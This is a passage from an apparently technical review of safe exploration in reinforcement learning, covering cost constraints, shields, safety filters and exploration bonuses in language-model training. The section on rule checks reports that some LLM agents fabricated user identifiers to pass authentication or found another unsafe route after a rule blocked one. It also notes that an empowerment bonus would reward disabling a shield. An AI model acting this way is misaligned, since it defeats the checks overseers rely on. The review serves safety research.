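Their remedy, MICE, resembles a count bonus with the sign reversed. The agent remembers states in which it incurred a cost and receives an additional intrinsic cost in similar states. MICE reduces this extra cost when the estimates become too high. On four simulated running tasks with speed limits, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. It also reduced violations on four navigation tasks, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. Adding a constant to the cost worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations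 than a constant of 3, so more caution alone does not explain MICE's advantage.

A memory of past harm can't help the agent avoid the first harm of each kind, and a novelty bonus rewards the agent for visiting states that the memory does not cover. MICE also relies on the environment to report costs without noise. Where costs are noisy, Gao and colleagues suggest remembering states with a high expected future cost instead.

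### Three strengths of limit

"Within the limit" can describe quite different amounts of harm. Suppose that a breakage costs 1 and training lasts 10,000 episodes:

| When the limit applies | Condition | Breakages it permits during training |
|---|---|---|
| On average, after training | J_C ≤ 0.05 for the final policy | Any number |
| On average, at every update | J_C ≤ 0.05 for every policy the agent uses | About 500, if discounting is ignored |
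| At every step, with high probability | No step with a breakage, with probability 95% | None, in 95% of training runs |

RCPO's guarantee is of the first kind, and CPO aims at the second. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, address the third, which they motivate with Mars rovers, where a single failure can end the mission. They require

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ bₜ at every step t

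where the threshold bₜ can change over time. This covers a limit on the total cost of each episode, because bₜ can be whatever remains of the budget. If the budget is 20 unsafe steps without discounting, the agent has a threshold of 1 after 19 of them and 0 after 20.

MASE estimates the cost of each action, with a margin of error wide enough to cover the true cost with high probability. The agent chooses only among actions whose estimate plus margin is within the threshold. If no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. Training then penalises the action that led to the stop by κ/u, where κ is a constant and u is the smallest margin among the available actions. With κ at 1, the penalty is 2 for a margin of 0.5 and 100 for a margin of 0.01. The penalty is therefore mild if the agent stopped only because its estimates were too uncertain, and severe if it was clearly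 heading for harm. MASE recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

The guarantee requires accurate margins and an emergency stop that works from every state. A rover on a steep slope may have no such stop. MASE also closely resembles the shields in the next section because it chooses among permitted actions.

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems, with a budget of 20 unsafe steps per episode. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode. CPO and a multiplier method repeatedly exceeded it, especially early in training but also after their policies had converged. This is partly because these two methods are designed to limit the average across episodes, and an agent that averages exactly 20 unsafe steps can exceed 20 in about half its episodes. MASE's final reward was lower than that of the other methods, which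 the researchers attribute to stops that cut exploration short.

### Exploring inside a region judged safe

MASE controls where the agent may go but gives it no particular reason to gather information. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, add one. Their agent learns a model of the world and keeps track of every version of it that fits the data within a margin of error. It judges each policy by the most costly version:

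P(π) = max over plausible models f of J_C(π, f)

In the practical form of the method, a policy counts as safe if P(π) is at most d. The agent learns in two stages. In the first, it ignores the task reward and runs the safe policy it expects to pass through the states where its model is most uncertain. This uncertainty is its only bonus. In the second, it drops the bonus and maximises the task reward among safe policies. As with information gain, the agent soon stops earning a bonus for watching the random screen.

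As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including those in the first stage. The agent also ends with a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a known cost function and at least one policy that is safe from the start. Under the proof, the first stage could be very long, because the bound on its number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

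On two small problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. The same method without the pessimistic maximum exceeded the cost limit, as did an earlier exploration method with no safety constraint, but both reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

The researchers also tested a neural network version that learned from camera images. A newly initialised network cannot predict which actions are dangerous, so they gave every method 200,000 steps to gather data without counting the costs. After that, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the alternatives but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe greatly outperformed an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the limit once. These results measure safety after the most dangerous period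 of learning, so they apply to robots that can practise first in a simulator or a padded room.

An agent may also have to explore before it has a task. In *CEM*, Yang and Spaan (2023) train an agent to visit states as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy, while keeping safety costs within a limit. The balance between these two goals depends on whether the agent currently meets the limit. They use fixed-length episodes and do not discount the costs, so a collision counts the same whenever it happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 would count less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Starting from the resulting policies, agents learned particular tasks more safely and quickly. The evidence is experimental, and *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) lists the work among the empirical studies in this area.

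### Falling back on a cautious policy

The proofs for ActSafe use a safe policy only as a starting point. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep such a policy available throughout training. Their method, SOOPER, takes a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

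Suppose that each look at the screen wears the equipment by 0.02, instead of occasionally breaking it, and that the cautious policy does the task at no cost. The limit is 0.05, and the agent pessimistically estimates the wear at 0.03 per look. The first look passes the test at 0.03, and the second at 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.047. A third would bring the total to 0.062, over the limit, so the cautious policy takes over and does the task. The actual cost is 0.038.

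The agent plans with its learned model, using the task reward plus

(λ_explore + λ_expand) × model uncertainty

The first weight makes the agent look for better ways to earn reward, and the second makes it gather data that will show that more policies are safe. During planning, an episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better itself. Because the agent explores while working on the task, Wendl and colleagues can limit the reward lost during training, and they prove that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe does not allow such a limit because it explores in a separate first stage.

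SOOPER stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks whose environments differed from the one where the cautious policy had trained. The researchers also ran it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Over five training runs, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the measured costs stayed within the limit throughout. This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can explore safely outside a simulator, but it comes from one car on one short task, and someone could reset the car between episodes.

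*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) used a similar idea earlier. One agent, the guide, learns to explore safely in a controlled setting where accidents are acceptable. It then protects a second agent, the student, while the student learns the real task.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a random sample of models. The agent may use a policy only if its cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every sampled model. This is safe if at least one of those models is close to the real world. If each model had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 models would give a 95% chance that at least one was. If the chance were 0.01%, it would take about 30,000 models. The general guarantee can require a very large number of models, but the researchers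 found that far fewer were enough in practice.

They also turn the exploration bonus into a constraint. At each episode the agent solves

maximise J_task(π) subject to cost ≤ limit in every sampled model, and information ≥ threshold

where information is the total model uncertainty along the agent's path. If the best policy for the task already passes through enough uncertain states, the last condition changes nothing. Exploration then costs no reward, and the designer has no bonus weight to tune, though the threshold still needs a value. When no safe policy can meet the threshold, exploration stops.

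On the pendulum and cart problems, this method stayed within the limit in every episode. Enforcing the limit only in the average model led to violations on both. In three runs on a real car, the method improved on its starting policy and again stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs.

### Pessimism about cost and optimism about reward

These methods add a margin for uncertainty to the agent's estimates of both reward and cost, which makes an unfamiliar option look attractive on reward but dangerous on cost. Suppose a new route has an estimated cost of 0.02 with a margin of 0.05. Its worst case is 0.07, so a limit of 0.05 rules it out, although the route is probably safe. Halving the margin would lower the worst case to 0.045 and permit the route, but the agent can't take the route to collect the data that would shrink the margin.

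The agent has to learn from similar places that it may already visit. Besides finding reward, exploring the uncertain parts of the permitted region therefore also shrinks the margins just outside it and enlarges the region. Optimism about reward alone does not achieve this, because it leads the agent to the most promising permitted policies, which may be far from the places where data would allow better ones. A bonus for visual novelty would be no more reliable, because a new image on the screen gives no information about the cost of the next route.

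Some safe policies stay out of reach however long the agent explores. If every gradual change from the starting policies to a better one passes through a policy that exceeds the limit, the agent never reaches the better one. Both As and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues therefore promise a nearly optimal policy only within the region that the agent can reach safely. Tighter limits can split this region into more pieces, and a weaker starting model has a similar effect because its margins are wider. In the example with wear, an agent whose pessimistic estimate was 0.06 instead of 0.03 would not look even once, and might never discover that the true figure was 0.02.

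An agent with no prior knowledge cannot show that any policy is safe, including its first. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed in that case. This knowledge can come from a simulator, recorded data or a supervised practice period, but an error in it can undermine every later guarantee.

### Harms without a cost function

A cost limit applies only to the harms the designer has included in the cost. If watching the screen wears out the equipment but nobody has defined a cost for wear, J_C is zero, the multiplier stays at zero and the agent watches the screen as before. Making the model more pessimistic or more accurate does not help, because wear has zero cost in every plausible world.

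Wendl and colleagues argue that separating cost from reward prevents agents from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour, a form of reward hacking. This holds for harms that the cost function measures, but the separation can increase other harms. For example, a constraint against colliding with furniture might lead a robot to take a longer route across a wet floor and damage the floor.

Wachi and colleagues let the agent learn the cost function from the costs it observes, while As and colleagues assume that the agent knows the function in advance. Neither method accounts for harm that produces no signal or appears only weeks later.

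A cautious policy learned from recordings of careful people may happen to avoid harms that the cost doesn't measure, because those people avoided them. But SOOPER hands control to this policy only when the measured cost is at risk of exceeding its limit, so an unmeasured harm never triggers the handover. The guide of Yang, Simão and colleagues gives somewhat broader protection, because training also pulls the student's behaviour towards the guide's while the student is unreliable. That pull weakens as the student improves, and so does any protection against unmeasured harms.

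## Shields that block unsafe actions

Most cost limits work through training. When the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty for harm rises and the policy gradually changes. A shield works outside the policy, checking each action against a safety rule before it takes effect and blocking or replacing any action that could break the rule. A larger bonus does not change what the shield permits, because the shield does not use reward. But the designer has to supply the rule and some model of the world, and an agent that seeks novelty can still waste time at the edge of what the shield allows.

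### From a rule to a set of safe states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(¬pit) means that at every step the agent is not in the pit.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model, which lists the states that each action might lead to. The list needs no probabilities, but it must include every outcome that can really occur.
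3. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can keep the rule for ever, even if the worst listed outcome happens every time.
4. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that set.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a safe one when necessary.

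The third step makes the shield act while a violation can still be avoided. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank that must not overflow. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and it can let in 2 litres a second while nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although the tank still has room.

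Suppose a robot on a 5 × 5 grid can stay where it is or move one cell in any of four directions. The centre cell is a pit, and the cell directly north of it is ice, where any action may send the robot sliding into the pit. The rule forbids only the pit, which leaves 24 cells. The algorithm then removes the ice, because no action there is certain to avoid the pit. The robot can safely stay put in each of the other 23 cells, so the calculation ends. The shield blocks six moves, three onto the pit and three onto the ice. If the robot earns a count bonus, it can explore all 23 safe cells, but the shield keeps it off the ice whatever the value of λ.

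Such a rule doesn't make the agent do its task. In the screen example, watching forever harms nobody, so the shield permits it. Adding the rule "the agent eventually does the task" wouldn't help, because no finite period of watching breaks it. A deadline works better: if the agent must finish within 11 steps and the task takes ten, the shield allows one look at the screen and blocks the second, whatever λ is. But the abstract model must then describe how to do the task, and a designer who can describe that has little need for an exploration bonus.

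### Probabilities and continuous actions

A shield that rules out every conceivable accident may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of harm from s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits only the least risky ones.

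Suppose each step starting on the ice has a 10% chance of ending in the pit. Moving onto the ice then has a risk of 0.1, since the robot can leave at the next step. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the move and a threshold of 0.1 permits it. But the shield applies the threshold to each move separately, so a robot that crosses the ice 20 times has an 88% chance of falling into the pit even though every move was within the limit.

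In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prevent this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. With a budget of 0.1, the robot can cross the ice once. If it survives, it has used up the budget, so the shield blocks a second crossing.

Both kinds of shield need a manageable number of states. For continuous actions such as speeds and forces, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller limits how fast h may fall, for example by requiring

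rate of change of h ≥ −0.5h

Let h be a robot's distance from a wall in metres. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, so it slows down as it gets closer and never hits the wall. If the agent proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted action, 2 metres per second. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this substitution is quick to compute for many physical systems, but that a suitable h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

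A learned safety layer uses a neural network to judge which actions are safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes such a filter in its tests. The filter learns in a simulator how safe each state is, along with a fallback policy that takes over when the proposed action looks dangerous. It can handle robots with dozens of sensor readings, for which exact calculation is infeasible, but the network can be wrong.

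| Method | What the designer needs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic shield | A rule and a list of all possible outcomes | No violation, if the list is complete |
| Probabilistic shield | The probability of each outcome | Risk after each permitted action, or over the whole run with a budget |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, a bound on disturbances, and h | The system stays in the safe region while the equations and bound hold |
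| Learned safety layer | A simulator or data that show what failure looks like | None in general, because the network can make mistakes |

### The attraction of a blocked region

The agent never visits a blocked state, so the state stays as novel as it was at the start. This gives the agent a reason to seek out the state if it predicts the novelty of states it has not yet visited, but no particular reason if it learns only from bonuses it has received.

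Suppose the second kind of agent stands beside the ice with λ = 0.1, and its task takes ten steps from there. It predicts a bonus of 0.1 for moving onto the ice, while delaying the task by a step would lose only 0.035, so it proposes the move. A post-posed shield makes it stay where it is. If the agent credits the result to staying, the action it carried out, its estimate for moving onto the ice does not change. It then proposes the same move at every later step and never does the task, just as if it were stuck in front of a random screen.

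If the agent instead credits the result to the move it proposed, it learns that proposing that move leaves it in the same cell. Each attempt earns only that cell's shrinking count bonus, so the agent stops trying the move after about eight attempts, as it did with the screen. A preemptive shield also avoids the trap, provided the agent leaves blocked moves out of its plans.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that when actions are continuous, replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one always gives an action on the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions disproportionately often. This happens even without an intrinsic bonus. With a bonus for novelty, a robot drawn to something new behind a wall would creep towards the wall and stay there.

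An empowerment bonus has the opposite effect and pushes the robot away from the shield's edge. In an open cell of the grid, the robot has five distinguishable options, so its empowerment is log 5, or 1.61. Beside the ice, one of the moves has the same result as staying, which lowers empowerment to log 4, or 1.39. The bonus would also reward the robot for switching the shield off if the grid contained a switch.

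These effects follow from how the methods work, but they still need testing, because neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor Krasowski and colleagues trained their agents with a novelty bonus.

### Which action gets the credit

When a shield replaces an action, the designer can credit the outcome to the proposed action, the executed action, or both. The designer can also subtract a penalty whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Crediting the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped only when the shield substituted the nearest safe action, and it hurt when the substitute was a random safe action.

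A penalty does not always help. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only one agent found the best path. It received no penalty and ranked three actions, so the shield could use its second or third choice if the first was unsafe. Agents with penalties settled on longer paths.

Crediting the proposed action without a penalty creates a problem if the designer later removes the shield. Suppose the robot has to wait for one step beside the ice. During training, "stay" and "move onto the ice" had the same result, so the agent learned the same value for both and may choose either. Without the shield, moving onto the ice can end in the pit. The danger is greater if the count bonus is still on, because the ice and the pit are the only cells the robot has never visited. Each would give the full bonus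 of λ, far more than any familiar cell.

Penalties make unsafe proposals less likely but don't rule them out, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, with or without penalties. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) proposes a method for agents that must eventually run without a shield. The method works out which violations would have happened without the shield and trains the policy to keep these imaginary violations within a limit.

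If a filter is added only after training, the agent may also keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which makes it jerk back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that training with the filter on reduced this behaviour, improved final performance and eliminated violations during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise trains robots with the learned filter they will use afterwards, so that they can learn strategies that seldom trigger it.

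### The effect on task return

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the return an agent can eventually achieve. They assume a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains and operates with this filter can still learn a policy as good as the best one that never breaks the safety rule. The proof also assumes that the reward for a given action in a given state never changes, which excludes a count bonus. For a permanent bonus that meets this condition, the theorem guarantees only that the agent can learn the best safe policy for the mixed objective, which may still involve watching the screen.

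The experiments tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. The stricter filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. It had no violations in five runs on each task. The other filter, a learned safety layer, had some violations, but fewer than either CPO or an agent with no filter. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered agent. The stricter filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because the car didn't waste time on crashes.

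In other tasks, the most rewarding behaviour is dangerous and safety has a price. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested one in which an agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Their shield has to learn the probabilities from the agent's own experience, and it considers the risk over a set number of future steps. The table gives results for the final policies, averaged over 100 training runs:

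| Shield | Task return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, looking 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the agent crashed in almost every episode, although training penalised crashes. A shield using the true probabilities cut this to 4.5% of episodes and kept about two thirds of the return. The learned shield had to give up more than half of that remaining return to be equally safe. A shield that looks too few steps ahead can also miss the danger completely. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then followed it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With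 a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

### Shields that have to learn the dangers

The learned shield hurts performance so much because, like the pessimistic cost limits in the previous section, it treats unfamiliar actions much like dangerous ones. Once the agent has found an acceptable route, the shield tends to keep it on that route. In a simulated aircraft task, a cautious shield was sometimes less safe than an optimistic one because it kept the agent on a mediocre route when a safer one may have existed.

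Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action 5% of the time without consulting the shield. When they shielded these actions too, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new, and on two of the five tasks it missed better routes. The unshielded actions provide data, but the agent is no longer strictly protected during training. Brorholt and colleagues suggest steering these actions towards less familiar states, much as a novelty bonus would, but have not tested this. Doing so would improve the estimates faster but also send the agent more often to the actions that the shield rates as most doubtful.

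Before training starts, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state, calculate a range that probably contains each true probability, and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. With 95% confidence, every policy that the shield permits meets the safety requirement, both during training and afterwards. Shields built from single best estimates often missed the requirement when there were few samples. The worst-case shields met it in the tests, though the tests used only three training runs and 15 evaluation episodes for each setting. With too few samples, no worst-case shield could satisfy the requirement.

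Collecting this data requires trying the dangerous actions. Showing with 95% confidence that a single action causes harm at most 5% of the time takes 59 trials without an accident. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. The researchers used a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Without a simulator, a robot would have to take the risks that the shield is supposed to prevent.

Shielding is harder when the agent cannot see its whole situation, because the shield has to allow for every state the agent might be in, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by building the shield from smaller, connected shields that each cover part of the problem.

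### Rule checks on language-model agents

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a payment system or a database, and software can check each call before it goes through. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent starts a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the user has to confirm it. Such a rule checks the current action without considering what that action makes unavoidable, much like a ban on the pit that doesn't cover the ice.

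Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after a rule blocked the direct one.

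*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checking each tool call against fixed rules before running it improved both safety and task success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the records. Without the checks, an agent could corrupt the records without detecting the error and make the task impossible to complete.

Unlike single-step rules, *ProbGuard* (2025) can predict some violations in advance. It models the agent's behaviour as a set of situations with probabilities of moving between them, and can intervene when a violation becomes likely. In tests on simulated driving and on agents that act in physical settings, it improved safety while preserving task performance. Its predictions rely on behaviour it has already modelled, so they may be least reliable when an agent explores something new.

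## Exploration bonuses in training language models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. This training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, so researchers have begun to add exploration bonuses. The bonuses compete with the task much as they do in games and robotics. A language model can be distracted by random text it produces itself, even without an outside source of randomness such as a screen showing random images.

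### Learning from checkable answers

This training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known solution. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is always the current state with that token added. The reward usually arrives only at the end, and the discount factor is usually 1.

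A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and compares them. Response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and two of eight responses are right. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As in Montezuma's Revenge, it has to succeed by chance before it can improve.

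Each success also makes the model more likely to answer the same way again. The entropy of its output can then fall sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse. If eight attempts all follow the same approach, the model has little chance of finding a better one.

An entropy bonus is the traditional remedy, but the survey describes its value for language models as unclear. Researchers have achieved strong results both with and without one.

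### What counts as novel text

As with images, exact counts are little use for long responses. Dai, Song and colleagues (*CDE*, 2025) tried counting similar responses together instead. They summarised each response using the model's internal activations, reduced the summary to a short code and counted how often each code appeared. Most responses got the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

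They therefore turned to surprise. For a response of T tokens, the bonus is

b = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the model's own probability for the token it chose. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is, equals e to the power b. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the bonus is 0.22.

Without a limit, this bonus would reward nonsense. A model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would receive a bonus of log 100,000, or about 11.5. At a weight of 1, the total reward for its wrong answer would be 10.5, compared with 1.22 for a right answer in familiar words. As with the random television, further training would not remove the incentive.

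The survey makes the same objection to bonuses for improbable tokens, which reward unusual wording as if it were a new idea. Some methods score the whole response instead, for example by estimating how often the model has reasoned in a similar way. Others use the model's confidence. One penalises confidence on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones, and another trains on it alone, with no task reward. A reward for confidence is close to the opposite of a reward for surprise, so researchers evidently do not yet agree on what a language model should explore.

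### How CDE caps the bonus

CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, limits the surprise bonus to a third of the size of the task reward. The total for a response is

r + λₜ × min( |r|/3, b )

where r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the weight λₜ falls during training. At a weight of 1, some possible totals are:

| Response | Surprise b | Bonus after the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
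| Right, familiar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Right, unusual | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, random tokens | 11.5 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

A wrong answer starts at −1 and the bonus is capped at a third, so its total never rises above −0.67, while a right answer always gets at least 1. The cap also removes most of the incentive to produce nonsense, because a response reaches it once its tokens have a typical probability below about 0.72, and making them even less likely adds no reward.

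The protection depends on how the designer scores wrong answers. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, the cap would also be 0, and only right answers could earn a bonus. That would be safer, but the model would have no incentive to vary its attempts at problems it cannot yet solve.

The surprise bonus favours unfamiliar answers among the right ones and leaves the most confident wrong answers with the lowest total reward. An entropy bonus does not make this distinction, because it depends on all the tokens the model might have chosen, not the one it chose. Dai and colleagues also found that the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones during ordinary GRPO training, but remained more confident in its right answers when trained with the surprise bonus.

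CDE has a second version for algorithms that learn a value function. It trains several value estimates on different samples of the data and uses their disagreement as the bonus, capped at a third of the size of the advantage. The disagreement fell steadily during training, so CDE kept the bonus's weight constant. With 16 estimates, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two estimates made almost no difference.

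### Groups with no right answer

The cap keeps a wrong answer's total reward negative, but GRPO trains on the advantage, which depends on how that total compares with the others in the group. Suppose all four responses to a problem are wrong, with surprises of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3. At a weight of 1, CDE gives them totals of −0.90, −0.80, −0.70 and −0.67. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.46, −0.37, 0.73 and 1.10. Training therefore makes the most surprising wrong answer more likely, despite its negative total.

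When every answer in a group gets the same task reward, lowering the bonus's weight has almost no effect on the advantages unless the weight is zero. At a weight of 0.01, the differences between the total rewards are a hundredth as large as at a weight of 1, but so is the standard deviation they are divided by. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation comes mostly from differences in task reward, so a smaller weight does weaken the bonus.

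On problems the model never solves, the bonus is the entire training signal. This may be useful, since it moves the model away from wrong answers it keeps repeating, but it may also teach the model to write oddly. The cap helps a little because nonsense scores no higher than a moderately unusual attempt, but both still score higher than a familiar one. CDE's training also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which might otherwise have limited such changes.

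### Two tests of the schedule

Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 300 steps on mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO raised its average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 9.2% to 48.2%. With the surprise bonus, accuracy depended on how the bonus's weight changed during training. A constant weight gave 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. A linear decline gave 48.7%, a cosine-shaped decline 49.7% and a stepwise decline 50.6%.

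The stepwise schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly. Dai and colleagues credit the stronger early exploration. Another possible reason, based on the arithmetic of all-wrong groups, is that lowering the weight gradually leaves the bonus at full strength in those groups until the weight reaches zero.

The gain of 2.4 points is small compared with the 39 that came from the task reward, and the paper does not report how much results varied across repeated training runs. The clearest improvement was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. When the weight on the reward for surprise was held constant, the share fell from 41.9% to 39.0%.

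Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, use a bonus that depends on the other responses in the group. For response k, it is

0.4 × ( Σ bⱼ/bₖ + b_min )

where the sum runs over all the responses less surprising than k, and b_min is the smallest surprise in the group. A more surprising response has more terms in its sum, but each term shrinks as bₖ grows. In one of the paper's examples, a right answer with a surprise of 0.14 scored 0.21, while another with a surprise of 2.36 scored only 0.16. The formula therefore discourages extreme strangeness even before any cap applies.

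ICPO then caps the bonus at half the task reward. The task reward is 0.9 for a right answer plus 0.1 for following the required format. When the bonus has full weight, a wrong answer in the required format can get up to 0.15, and a right answer in that format gets at least 1. A wrong answer in the wrong format gets nothing. The bonus's weight rises over the first 40% of training, because it is hard to tell a promising unusual answer from noise early on, and then falls.

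Wang and colleagues tested this schedule on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on four general and three mathematics benchmarks:

| Schedule for the weight | General | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| Constant | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| Linear decline | 56.1% | 50.5% |
| Rise, then constant | 56.4% | 50.6% |
| Rise, then decline | 57.2% | 51.9% |

Both studies found that a constant weight did little for mathematics and that the best schedule ended with a decline. They differ on how to begin, since CDE did best with a strong bonus from the start. The models, training data and bonuses differed, so both results may be right. Wang and colleagues call the decline essential, but a gentle start seems to have mattered about as much, since the schedule that rose and then stayed constant did slightly better than the linear decline. The differences are small.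 Most of the last improvement in mathematics comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.3%, the equivalent of one problem. In the same set of tests, CDE scored 55.9% and 51.0%, between ordinary GRPO and ICPO.

In another experiment on the groups without contrast, they trained the model again using only the problems on which its responses had been all right or all wrong. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 56.2% with GRPO and to 68.5% with ICPO. The model can evidently learn something useful from the bonus when task rewards do not separate the responses. However, the training set included problems the model had always solved, where favouring a less familiar right answer carries little risk, so the result does not show how much the model learned from the all-wrong groups.

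### A novelty bonus for search agents

Novelty has a more natural definition for agents that use tools, because the designer can compare what they find. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. In one version, the agent also earned 0.1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs.

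They then gave each agent 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions. The original model solved 77 at least once, the agent trained on the task reward alone solved 81, and the agent with the bonus solved 78. But a memory conflict on the shared computers had stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The agent without the bonus also solved 78 at step 850, so the comparison does not show that the bonus did harm. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative rather than definitive.

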